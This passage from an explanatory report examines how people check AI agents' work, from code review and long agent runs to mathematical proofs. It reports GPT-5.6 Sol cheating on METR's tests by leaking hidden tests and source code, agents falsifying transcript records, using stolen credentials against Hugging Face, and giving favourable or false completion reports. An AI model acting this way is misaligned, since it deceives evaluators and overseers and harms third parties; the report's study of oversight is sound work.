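| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 1 of 167 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0 of 8 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1 of 33 |
| People | 11.5% | not studied |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 29 of 49 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 25 of 107 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. The two agents with the highest revert rates, Copilot and Devin, were also the ones whose changes reviewers most often sent back or corrected. If human attention were the main thing preventing reverts, one would expect the agents that received more correction to have lower revert rates. Perhaps people gave Codex easier tasks that needed little correction. Projects with attentive reviewers may also notice more faults after merging, which would make their revert rates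 look worse. Nobody assigned the agents to tasks at random, so the figures can't show whether either explanation is right or how the agents rank in quality. Kraishan also identified reverts by the wording of later changes, and so missed faulty code that someone rewrote without saying so.

The size of a change also affects reviewers' time. Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for those written by people. Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for other agents' pull requests.

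### From written code to released software

If human work such as review limits what a team can deliver, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared their output.

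Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. With every generation of tools included, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, *commits* (saved sets of changes) rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The researchers also found more new apps in four app stores, but no increase in how much people used them.

To explain the shrinking gains, they model software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The *elasticity of substitution* describes how easily one of these can replace the other. A value of 0 means that they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The researchers estimate 0.25, which is close to that. For one stage with equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the model gives

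output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1, so output is also 1. If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. Such a team would benefit most from more human time or a way to need less of it.

Demirer and colleagues name review as one of the human stages, but deciding what to build, testing it and preparing a release also take people's time, so their estimate does not show that review is the bottleneck. A release can also contain any number of changes, so a 20% rise in releases might come with a larger rise in what each one offers. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads. Their figures are consistent with the backlog in the 60-changes-a-week example, but do not measure how long code waited for a reviewer.

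### Half a million lines in eleven days

In some projects, no reviewer could have kept up. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has described using AI to move it from Zig to another programming language. The original code had 535,496 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

The engineer would have had to read about 2,030 lines an hour, day and night, to get through that much code in 11 days. At 200 lines an hour, an assumed rate for careful reading, it would take about 2,680 hours, or 67 working weeks of 40 hours. At that rate, the median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey, who spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, would need between five and nine years. Even at 500 lines an hour, the reading would take almost 27 weeks of full-time work. These estimates use the line count of the old code, and the new version may be longer or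 shorter.

Engineers can check a port like this another way, because the new program should do what the old one does. They can run both on the same inputs and investigate only the differences, which takes far less work than reading every line. But the comparison covers only the inputs they try, and it doesn't show whether people will be able to understand and repair the new code.

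## Judging the result of a long run by an AI agent

When an agent has worked for hours, an evaluator has to judge more than its code, because the agent may also have changed files, settings or data. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to move its patient records to a new database and merge the duplicates. The agent works for eight hours and issues 500 commands. Afterwards, a programmer has to decide whether the staff can start using the new database, although she sees only part of what happened at each stage.

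| Stage | What the agent does | What the programmer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Receives the request | The whole request, since she wrote it |
| Plan | Proposes to copy the records, merge duplicates and test the result | A page of text |
| Permission | Asks before it runs certain commands | One command at a time, with little context |
| Work | Runs commands, reads the results and fixes problems | Nothing, unless she opens the trajectory |
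| Delegation | Gives parts of the job to other agents | Nothing, unless she opens their trajectories too |
| Testing | Writes tests and runs them | The number of tests that passed |
| Final report | Describes the finished work | A page of text and the new database |

She could read the whole trajectory, but at two minutes per command this would take almost 17 hours, twice as long as the agent took.

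Even then, she might miss an error that later steps build on. Suppose the agent decides at step 40 to treat a missing date of birth as a match. Later steps merge records by this rule, count the merges and confirm the count. These steps all look correct to anyone who didn't notice the decision at step 40.

Some effects of the run don't appear in the finished database. To speed up the merging, the agent may have copied the records to an unprotected folder and left them there. The programmer could inspect every table in the new database without finding the copy.

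If she doesn't read the trajectory, she has to rely on the agent's report that all the tests passed. The agent wrote those tests, and they follow the same rule about missing dates.

### How the risk grows with the number of steps

A simple formula shows why length matters. Let e be the probability that a step goes wrong, d the probability that a reviewer catches the error, and n the number of steps. Then

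chance that an uncaught error remains = 1 − (1 − e(1 − d))^n

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors. The chance that at least one error goes uncaught is about 6% for 20 steps, 26% for 100 and 78% for 500. To keep that chance at 6% over 500 steps, the reviewer would have to catch almost 99% of the errors.

These figures are too simple, partly because agents correct some of their own mistakes. If the agent repairs nine out of ten errors before it finishes, the 78% falls to about 14%. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The researchers had told the main agent to double-check the helpers' work, and it noticed the problem every time. These are only the cases that the researchers know about.

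Errors also tend to come in groups, because one bad decision can spoil many steps. If the same number of steps go wrong, but in groups of five, and the reviewer catches or misses each group as a whole, the chance that an uncaught error remains after 500 steps falls from 78% to 26%. However, an error that does remain affects more of the work.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, found this kind of grouping in software work. They gave agents 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests such as "build this interpreter" and then "upgrade it to the next version of the language". Agents had two to four hours for each request and started from the code they had left after the previous one. Hidden tests scored their work on every request. Agents passed 70.2% of the requests that followed a success, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

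The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the requests. If its successes had been independent, it would have completed about 1% of the tasks with eight requests, the median length. It completed 18.5% of all tasks. But early errors didn't necessarily cause all the later ones, because the 70.2% and 14.1% combine nine models and 69 tasks. Part of the difference between them comes from strong models on easy tasks and weak models on hard ones. To separate the two explanations, Zeng and colleagues would have to start agents from correct code at each request, which they leave for future work.

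The formula also assumes that someone has to read the steps to find an error, but some results can be checked without reading the steps. The hospital could ask senior staff to audit 100 merges chosen at random. If 5% of all the merges were wrong, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one wrong merge, whether the run had 20 steps or 500. But the audit would not reveal the copy of the records in the unprotected folder.

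### How far to trust the agent's report

Zeng and colleagues also compared agents' final reports with the results of the hidden tests. Agents declared the work complete, without naming any problem, for 73% of the requests they passed and 52% of those they failed. An evaluator who believed these reports would have a false positive rate of 52%.

| Model | Requests failed | Requests failed when the report named no problem |
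|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

After a clean report from Claude Opus 5.5, an evaluator could lower their estimate of the chance of failure from 43% to 26%, but a clean report from Grok 4.7 barely helped them judge whether the run had failed.

The agents were not necessarily dishonest, because an agent could believe it had finished and be nearly right. A request counted as failed if a single hidden check failed, and some requests required the agent to make code run faster than an expert's version. Only 12% of the failed attempts came within five minutes of the time limit, so most agents had time left.

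Agents often stopped as soon as the visible tests and their own tests passed. In one task, an agent had to write software that calculates where things go on a web page. The visible tests included only two for *floats*, elements that text flows around, while the hidden tests included 22. The agent's program passed every visible test but got the size of floats wrong. Tests that an agent writes can also miss errors, because they repeat any misunderstanding it has of the request.

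Successful agents more often compared their work with something independent. In a task to move an old program to newer software, one agent upgraded a component without being asked, which sent two web requests to the wrong place. Another agent made the same upgrade, compared the new program's behaviour with the original's, noticed the difference and undid the change. An evaluator who cannot read a whole trajectory could therefore start by finding out what the agent compared its work with, which usually takes much less reading.

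The trajectory sometimes contained clear evidence of a fault. One agent's own checking tool flagged 11 parts of its program, and the agent decided they were acceptable. Another agent reversed the order of two items in an email command to match a test it had written, although the official standard was in its working folder. A person who read those steps could have caught both mistakes.

### When the result passes and the run broke the rules

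A test of the finished product can also mislead if the agent cheated. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR calculates this from how consistently a model completes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Task length is the time a person takes, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, so a model with a time horizon of eight hours might finish an eight-hour task in forty minutes.

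METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested using the same software.

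| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Scoring cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. The tasks take people a day at most, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours also requires extending the trend far beyond them.

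Even the lowest figure depends on how well METR detects cheating, because an attempt with undetected cheating would count as a success. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does not explain how METR found the cheating. In a progress report, METR (2025) described using simple methods to monitor models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write as they work, for signs of reward hacking. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited chain of thought, so METR may have used a similar method in June.

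To judge the model despite this, METR relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond others at software and research tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions for them.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

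### Research that the original authors rejected

No test suite can determine whether research is good. To find out how well agents do research, Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's main question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

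One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data differed from the old in a way that made the predictions less accurate, but not when the difference was harmless.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults in rented computers and produced complete papers. The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving the one on personality a 2 and the one on the alarm a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

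The faults the reviewers caught required very different amounts of knowledge to find. Anyone could have seen that both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. It took close reading to notice that the alarm paper described one statistical test in the main text and a different one in an appendix. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, recognised its proposed alarm as either an existing method or part of another one, which a reader from a different field would probably have missed.

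Nguyen objected mainly to the agent's reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could help. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, questioned its measurements. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. The model might therefore have scored high only because it had picked up the vocabulary. He also objected that the agent had chosen its five main traits by hand, and that its results did not hold when it extended them to ten traits. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to make it clearer.

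Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because a review like this takes days, but they don't report the hours. The reviewers had also already spent months on the same questions. An ordinary conference referee has a few hours and may not know the topic well. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

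The agents' logs showed problems that the finished papers did not. The alarm paper presents a thorough negative result, but the agent had given up on all six of its approaches within the first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, even though it had more than 100 hours left. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One of the agents had also saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository, where someone who read only the paper would not see it.

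The agents did not hide their poor results. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and Nguyen praised the alarm paper for documenting its limitations openly. But the agents' final reports were too favourable in one respect. Several AI tools had reviewed the drafts, and both agents cited the recommendation of the most lenient one, although the others had been much more critical.

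The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. These are reasons to be cautious about the exact scores, but the published reviews list specific faults that other experts can check. A rerun of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software also produced underpowered experiments and no new contribution.

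A more important limit is that both papers were plainly bad. The study shows that experts with enough time can recognise poor research by an agent. It does not measure their false positive rate on otherwise good papers with one subtle error, which would be a harder test. Developers of research agents also seldom help with judging originality, which troubled Nguyen. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems and found that developers reported any method for checking whether a result was new for only 38% of them.

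### A record too large for people to read

A trajectory can reveal cheating or a half-hearted search only if someone reads it. An extreme case of this problem followed a security evaluation in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated on a shared message board and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators worked through the records during six days at OpenAI.

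About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long. If each transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of computing credits. These agents looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for people to read. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check samples of it, but a single message rarely made sense without a lot of context.

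METR knows that the AI readers made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third summarised a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR expects that other errors remain.

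GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were using a model to report on the behaviour of its own copies. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule that out.

Sampling worked better for the narrower question of whether the transcripts were complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript step that had sent each one. From this they concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

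The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either, because in about 7% of them agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. A more skilful forgery might have left no trace, although METR thinks agents capable of one would probably have left some clumsier attempts behind. METR is less confident in its account of this incident than in accounts of simpler ones that people could investigate by hand, but it says it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

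### Approving actions during the run

A user can also try to stop mistakes as they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention.

Users approved 93% of these requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A high approval rate does not prove that users approve without looking, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were bad.

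A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports Anthropic's finding that people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), so their false positive rate, the share of dangerous commands they approved, was about 86%. They blocked around 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The step formula assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of errors at every step, but these reviewers started far below that and got worse.

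An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used such comparisons to justify letting the classifier replace most permission requests. The company has an interest in this conclusion because its agent can then work longer without interruptions. The 89% also does not measure how many safe commands the classifier blocked. But the test would need to have a very large error for the people's 13.6% to reflect effective supervision.

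Many users had already stopped approving each step. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code use, new users let the agent run without any permission requests in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users gave it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they were watching for trouble instead of checking every action. The Decoder describes the increase in interruptions as small. Users can interrupt a run only while they are watching it, and few people will watch one for eight hours.

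Users seem to look at plans more carefully than at individual commands. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Some of these rejections may only mean that the user wanted something else, so the figure does not show how many bad plans people catch. A plan puts many decisions on one page, so a user can object to them before the agent acts. But it can't include decisions the agent makes later. The hospital's agent made up its rule about missing dates of birth at step 40, after the programmer had approved the plan.

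## Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language

People have to judge a mathematical proof written in ordinary language by reading it, because they cannot run it to see whether it works. Journals have a *referee*, an expert in the subject, check a paper before publication. AI systems now write proofs of research-level results, often in ordinary mathematical prose that a proof assistant such as Lean cannot check directly.

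### How a referee reads a proof

A proof is a chain of statements, and each one must follow from earlier statements or from known results. Here is a well-known false proof that 2 = 1:

1. Let a and b be equal numbers other than zero, so a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b²: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

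Step 5 is wrong because it divides by a − b, which is zero. The proof therefore establishes nothing, even though every other step is valid. Here the reader knows to look for a mistake because the conclusion is absurd, but a research result usually sounds plausible whether or not its proof works.

Spot checks could reveal bad merges in the hospital's database, but they are little use for proofs, because a single false step can invalidate a proof. If one step in a 200-step proof is false, a random sample of 100 steps has an even chance of missing it. An error can also invalidate other proofs that rely on the flawed one. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes two proofs that Google DeepMind's AI agent Aletheia wrote for one problem. The first contained a "highly concealed, fatal error" and the second relied on the first, so both failed.

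Referees therefore look for the step where the real difficulty lies, compare cited theorems with their sources, and try claims out on examples. Some errors are much easier to find this way than others. Three cases come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, summarise what the referees found:

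- One solution to a geometry problem began with two false inequalities. Enlarging the shapes by a factor c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so the inequalities cannot hold at every size. This check takes a few lines.
- Another solution to the same problem relied on a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was practically the statement to be proved. A referee has to open the paper, or know it well, to find out.
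- A solution about random processes used a cited theorem as if it held at every point. It holds only *almost everywhere*, which allows exceptions that together have size zero, and those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

### What good writing no longer reveals

Referees used to get some warning from the way a paper was written. An author who misused standard terms or could not organise an argument had often made deeper mistakes too. Language models can write in a competent mathematical style whether or not the argument works. Referees rejected one First Proof solution that was clearly written but had a vague paragraph about standard arguments and some irrelevant citations in place of the crucial step. They judged another solution correct, although one of them called it the most poorly written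 of the four solutions to its problem.

Careful detail in one part of a proof has also become a weaker sign that the rest is careful. A person who proves small facts thoroughly will probably take at least as much care over large ones. But Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to give meticulous detail in routine parts and little or no justification for the hardest steps. A referee who judged such a proof by its first few pages could easily trust it too much.

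Some of the old signs of a bad proof still helped referees judge Momus, the weakest of the four systems, which produced a passing solution to only one problem. Its failures included sentences that referees could not parse and a made-up definition, although technical faults had also corrupted some of its runs. Some of the stronger systems' failures were also easy to spot because the solutions included explicit statements that they were incomplete.

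### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

Someone can also be wrong about what a correct proof has achieved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

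Even after checking every step of a proof, a reader has to search the literature to find out whether someone has already published it, and even specialists miss things. The First Proof team wanted only problems without a published solution, but a proof nearly identical to one of theirs turned out to exist, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. For the next batch, the team dropped a problem after an AI search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. AI search can therefore make novelty easier to judge, provided that people cite the papers it finds and don't present their contents as new proofs.

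### From public debate to appointed referees

First Proof began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians published ten problems and kept their own proofs, each roughly five pages or less, secret for about a week. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set no formal grading scheme in *First Proof*. They noted that a problem can have several valid proofs, so an expert has to assess each answer on its merits. When the team tried public AI models on the problems, it got confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct.

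OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Six days after publication, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five attempts as likely correct and the attempt at problem 2 as probably wrong. The company attributed the change to the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. For some problems, its staff had chosen the best of several attempts, so human selection did not guarantee a correct proof.

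Nobody issued official verdicts on the first batch. A later Scientific American article, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six of Aletheia's, though experts disagreed about one of those six. In *RMA* (2026), a paper on another AI system, at least three experts per problem graded first-batch solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution counted as correct only if all the experts accepted it, and as inconclusive if they disagreed.

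For the second batch, in June 2026, the First Proof team took control of both the testing and the grading.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | The organisers |
| Human help for the AI | Possible, and nobody verified it | Almost certainly none |
| Who judged the proofs | Anyone who joined the discussion | About 30 experts, who did not know which system wrote what |
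| Readers per proof | No set number | Two or three |
| Possible verdicts | Informal consensus | Essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, reject |

The team also told referees to recommend minor revisions for a proof with an error or gap only if they were sure that a specialist could fix the flaw and that nobody would need to check the correction. Otherwise, referees were to recommend major revisions or rejection.

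The four systems produced 39 solutions. The editors rated 5 as essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, and both ratings counted as passes. They asked for major revisions to 3 and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

The referees did most of this work during a two-day meeting at Harvard. If all 30 spent both days grading, they used about a day and a half of expert time per solution. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its solutions for about $12 each. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett (2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*) that the grading was a "painful, thankless task". Howlett notes that journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof, although much of that is presumably waiting time.

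The referees also had an advantage that journal referees seldom have, because the problems already had human solutions. For example, they could reject one submission because it tried to prove the opposite of the known answer. If the problem had been open, they would have had to find the false step.

The referees mostly agreed. Where the editors' summaries describe a split, it was between neighbouring verdicts, such as major revisions and rejection, though Howlett reports that some answers were close to the pass mark. The referees could ask each other mathematical questions during the meeting, so they did not reach their verdicts fully independently. Their false positive rate is unknown because, as with METR's maintainers, there was no more authoritative verdict to compare theirs with.

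The third batch, in October 2026, gave AI systems a reason to withhold doubtful proofs. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a blank or openly partial answer scored 0. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and p is the chance that a proof is correct, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Submitting a proof is therefore worthwhile only if it is more likely right than wrong. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege, a system that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted proofs for only five of the ten problems, and three passed. Referees had five fewer proofs to read, but this reduction depends on the system's ability to recognise its own weak proofs.

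Among the best systems, GPT-6 Astra produced passing solutions to seven problems, and ProofCouncil, which combines several models, did so for nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling these figures with those from the second batch, because the problems and scoring had changed. The proofs were still hard to read. According to *First Proof* (2026), a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

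### Checking the unit-distance disproof

In May 2026, mathematicians had to check an AI proof about a famous problem without a human solution to compare it with. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four such pairs. In 1946, Erdős found that points in a suitably scaled grid have slightly more than n such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. His conjecture was that the number of pairs stays below any power of n with a fixed exponent above 1, such as n^1.01, once n is large enough.

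On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model constructed ever larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs one unit apart, where ε is a fixed number above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed positive value, however small, contradicts the conjecture.

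Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI wrote this companion paper, which contains a shorter proof and their comments. They do not say how many hours the checking took. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he writes that it "did not take long" to convince himself that the proof was correct. Timothy Gowers says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to check the details, although he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

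The mathematicians also made the proof easier to check. The model's version had to control many prime numbers at once, and Will Sawin noticed that one was enough. Victor Wang says verification went relatively smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages and needs only a graduate course or two in number theory. He suspects that people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument. Other mathematicians soon reworked the result, and rewriting a proof or building on it gives people more chances to find a mistake. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an explicit bound by Sawin and an online discussion that began the day after the announcement. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) also cites an explanation that Terence Tao published in July.

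This is close to a best case for human checking, because the problem was famous enough to attract leading experts and the proof was correct. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, notes that the result leaves out the times AI claimed a proof and was wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people than to produce a correct argument. Less famous results will also compete for the same experts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half each, checking them would take about 1,100 expert-days.

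### How closely graders agree

The most precise figures on agreement come from much easier mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 answers from high-school exams. Experts scored each answer against a reference solution, with points for each step. A second person then scored 50 of them without seeing the first scores, and four AI models scored all 224.

| Grader | Same score as the expert | Two or more points away |
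|---|---|---|
| Second person (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

The two people gave different scores for nine of the 50 answers, always by less than two points. With so few answers, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Even so, an unclear marking scheme can't explain the models' much larger deviations.

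Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the human score by at least two points. In 20 of them, the disagreement was mainly about logical rigour, with people penalising gaps more severely than the model did. This matters for research proofs because AI-written ones often lack justification at the hardest step.

All four models agreed with the experts more often on AI-written answers to the same exam questions. Gemini 3 Pro's exact agreement rose to 67.6%. No second person re-marked those answers, so this can't be compared with the rate of agreement between human markers. The results may not apply to research, where referees have no points scheme and often no reference solution. Newer models may also be better graders.

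### Length, expertise and new ideas

A proof can be hard to check because it is long, because few people know the field, or because its ideas are new. The episodes show most clearly that expertise matters. Litt could quickly check a proof that Gowers could not assess in detail. One referee in the second batch wrote that a solution about von Neumann algebras, a specialised part of analysis, was "not really understandable" except to a limited number of experts. The referee thought even an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it properly. Such experts can also be hard to recruit. The First Proof team needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem.

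New ideas were less of a problem for reviewers. ProofCouncil solved a second-batch problem about random processes using a different method from the human solution, and it proved a slightly stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The unit-distance proof also combined ideas in a new way, but most of those ideas were already in the literature, so specialists could recognise them.

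Neither First Proof nor the unit-distance disproof tested how well people can check very long proofs. First Proof limited the AI solutions in the second batch to 12 pages, and the shortened unit-distance proof is a few pages long. Even a short proof can take a long time to check if it leaves something out. One ProofCouncil solution relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees spent a long time looking for a way to prove it and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The editors rejected the solution.

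Experts could follow every proof they accepted in these episodes. The hardest to follow was a second-batch solution about lattices, which all three referees judged correct although one found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Experts can also come to accept a proof gradually. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes how three outside experts first judged an AI solution to an open problem to be new and "likely correct". They and the mathematician who had submitted the problem later verified most of the solution while preparing a follow-up paper.

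These cases can't show that experts can follow every correct AI proof. First Proof chose problems with short human solutions, and referees accept a proof only after they have followed it. They would reject a correct proof that nobody could follow, or leave it under review.

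## Proofs checked by machine, and what people still have to read

A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm a proof that no referee has followed, as long as someone writes both the theorem and the proof in its formal language. People then have much less to read, but they still have to read the formal statement of the theorem, which can contain errors that are hard to see.

### How Lean checks a proof

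This is a complete theorem and proof in Lean:

```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k : Nat, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement. It means that for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on), there is a natural number k such that n + n = 2 × k. In ordinary words, adding a whole number to itself gives an even number.

The second line is the proof. It sets k to n and justifies that choice with `Nat.two_mul`, the theorem in Lean's library that 2 × n = n + n. The ending `.symm` swaps the two sides of the equation.

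A small program called the *kernel* then checks the proof:

1. The value given for k is a natural number, as the statement requires.
2. The library theorem, applied to n, gives 2 × n = n + n.
3. Turned around, this is n + n = 2 × n.
4. The result is exactly the equation in the statement, with n in place of k.

If the proof had given n + 1 as the value for k, the statement would have required n + n = 2 × (n + 1). The fourth check would have failed, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

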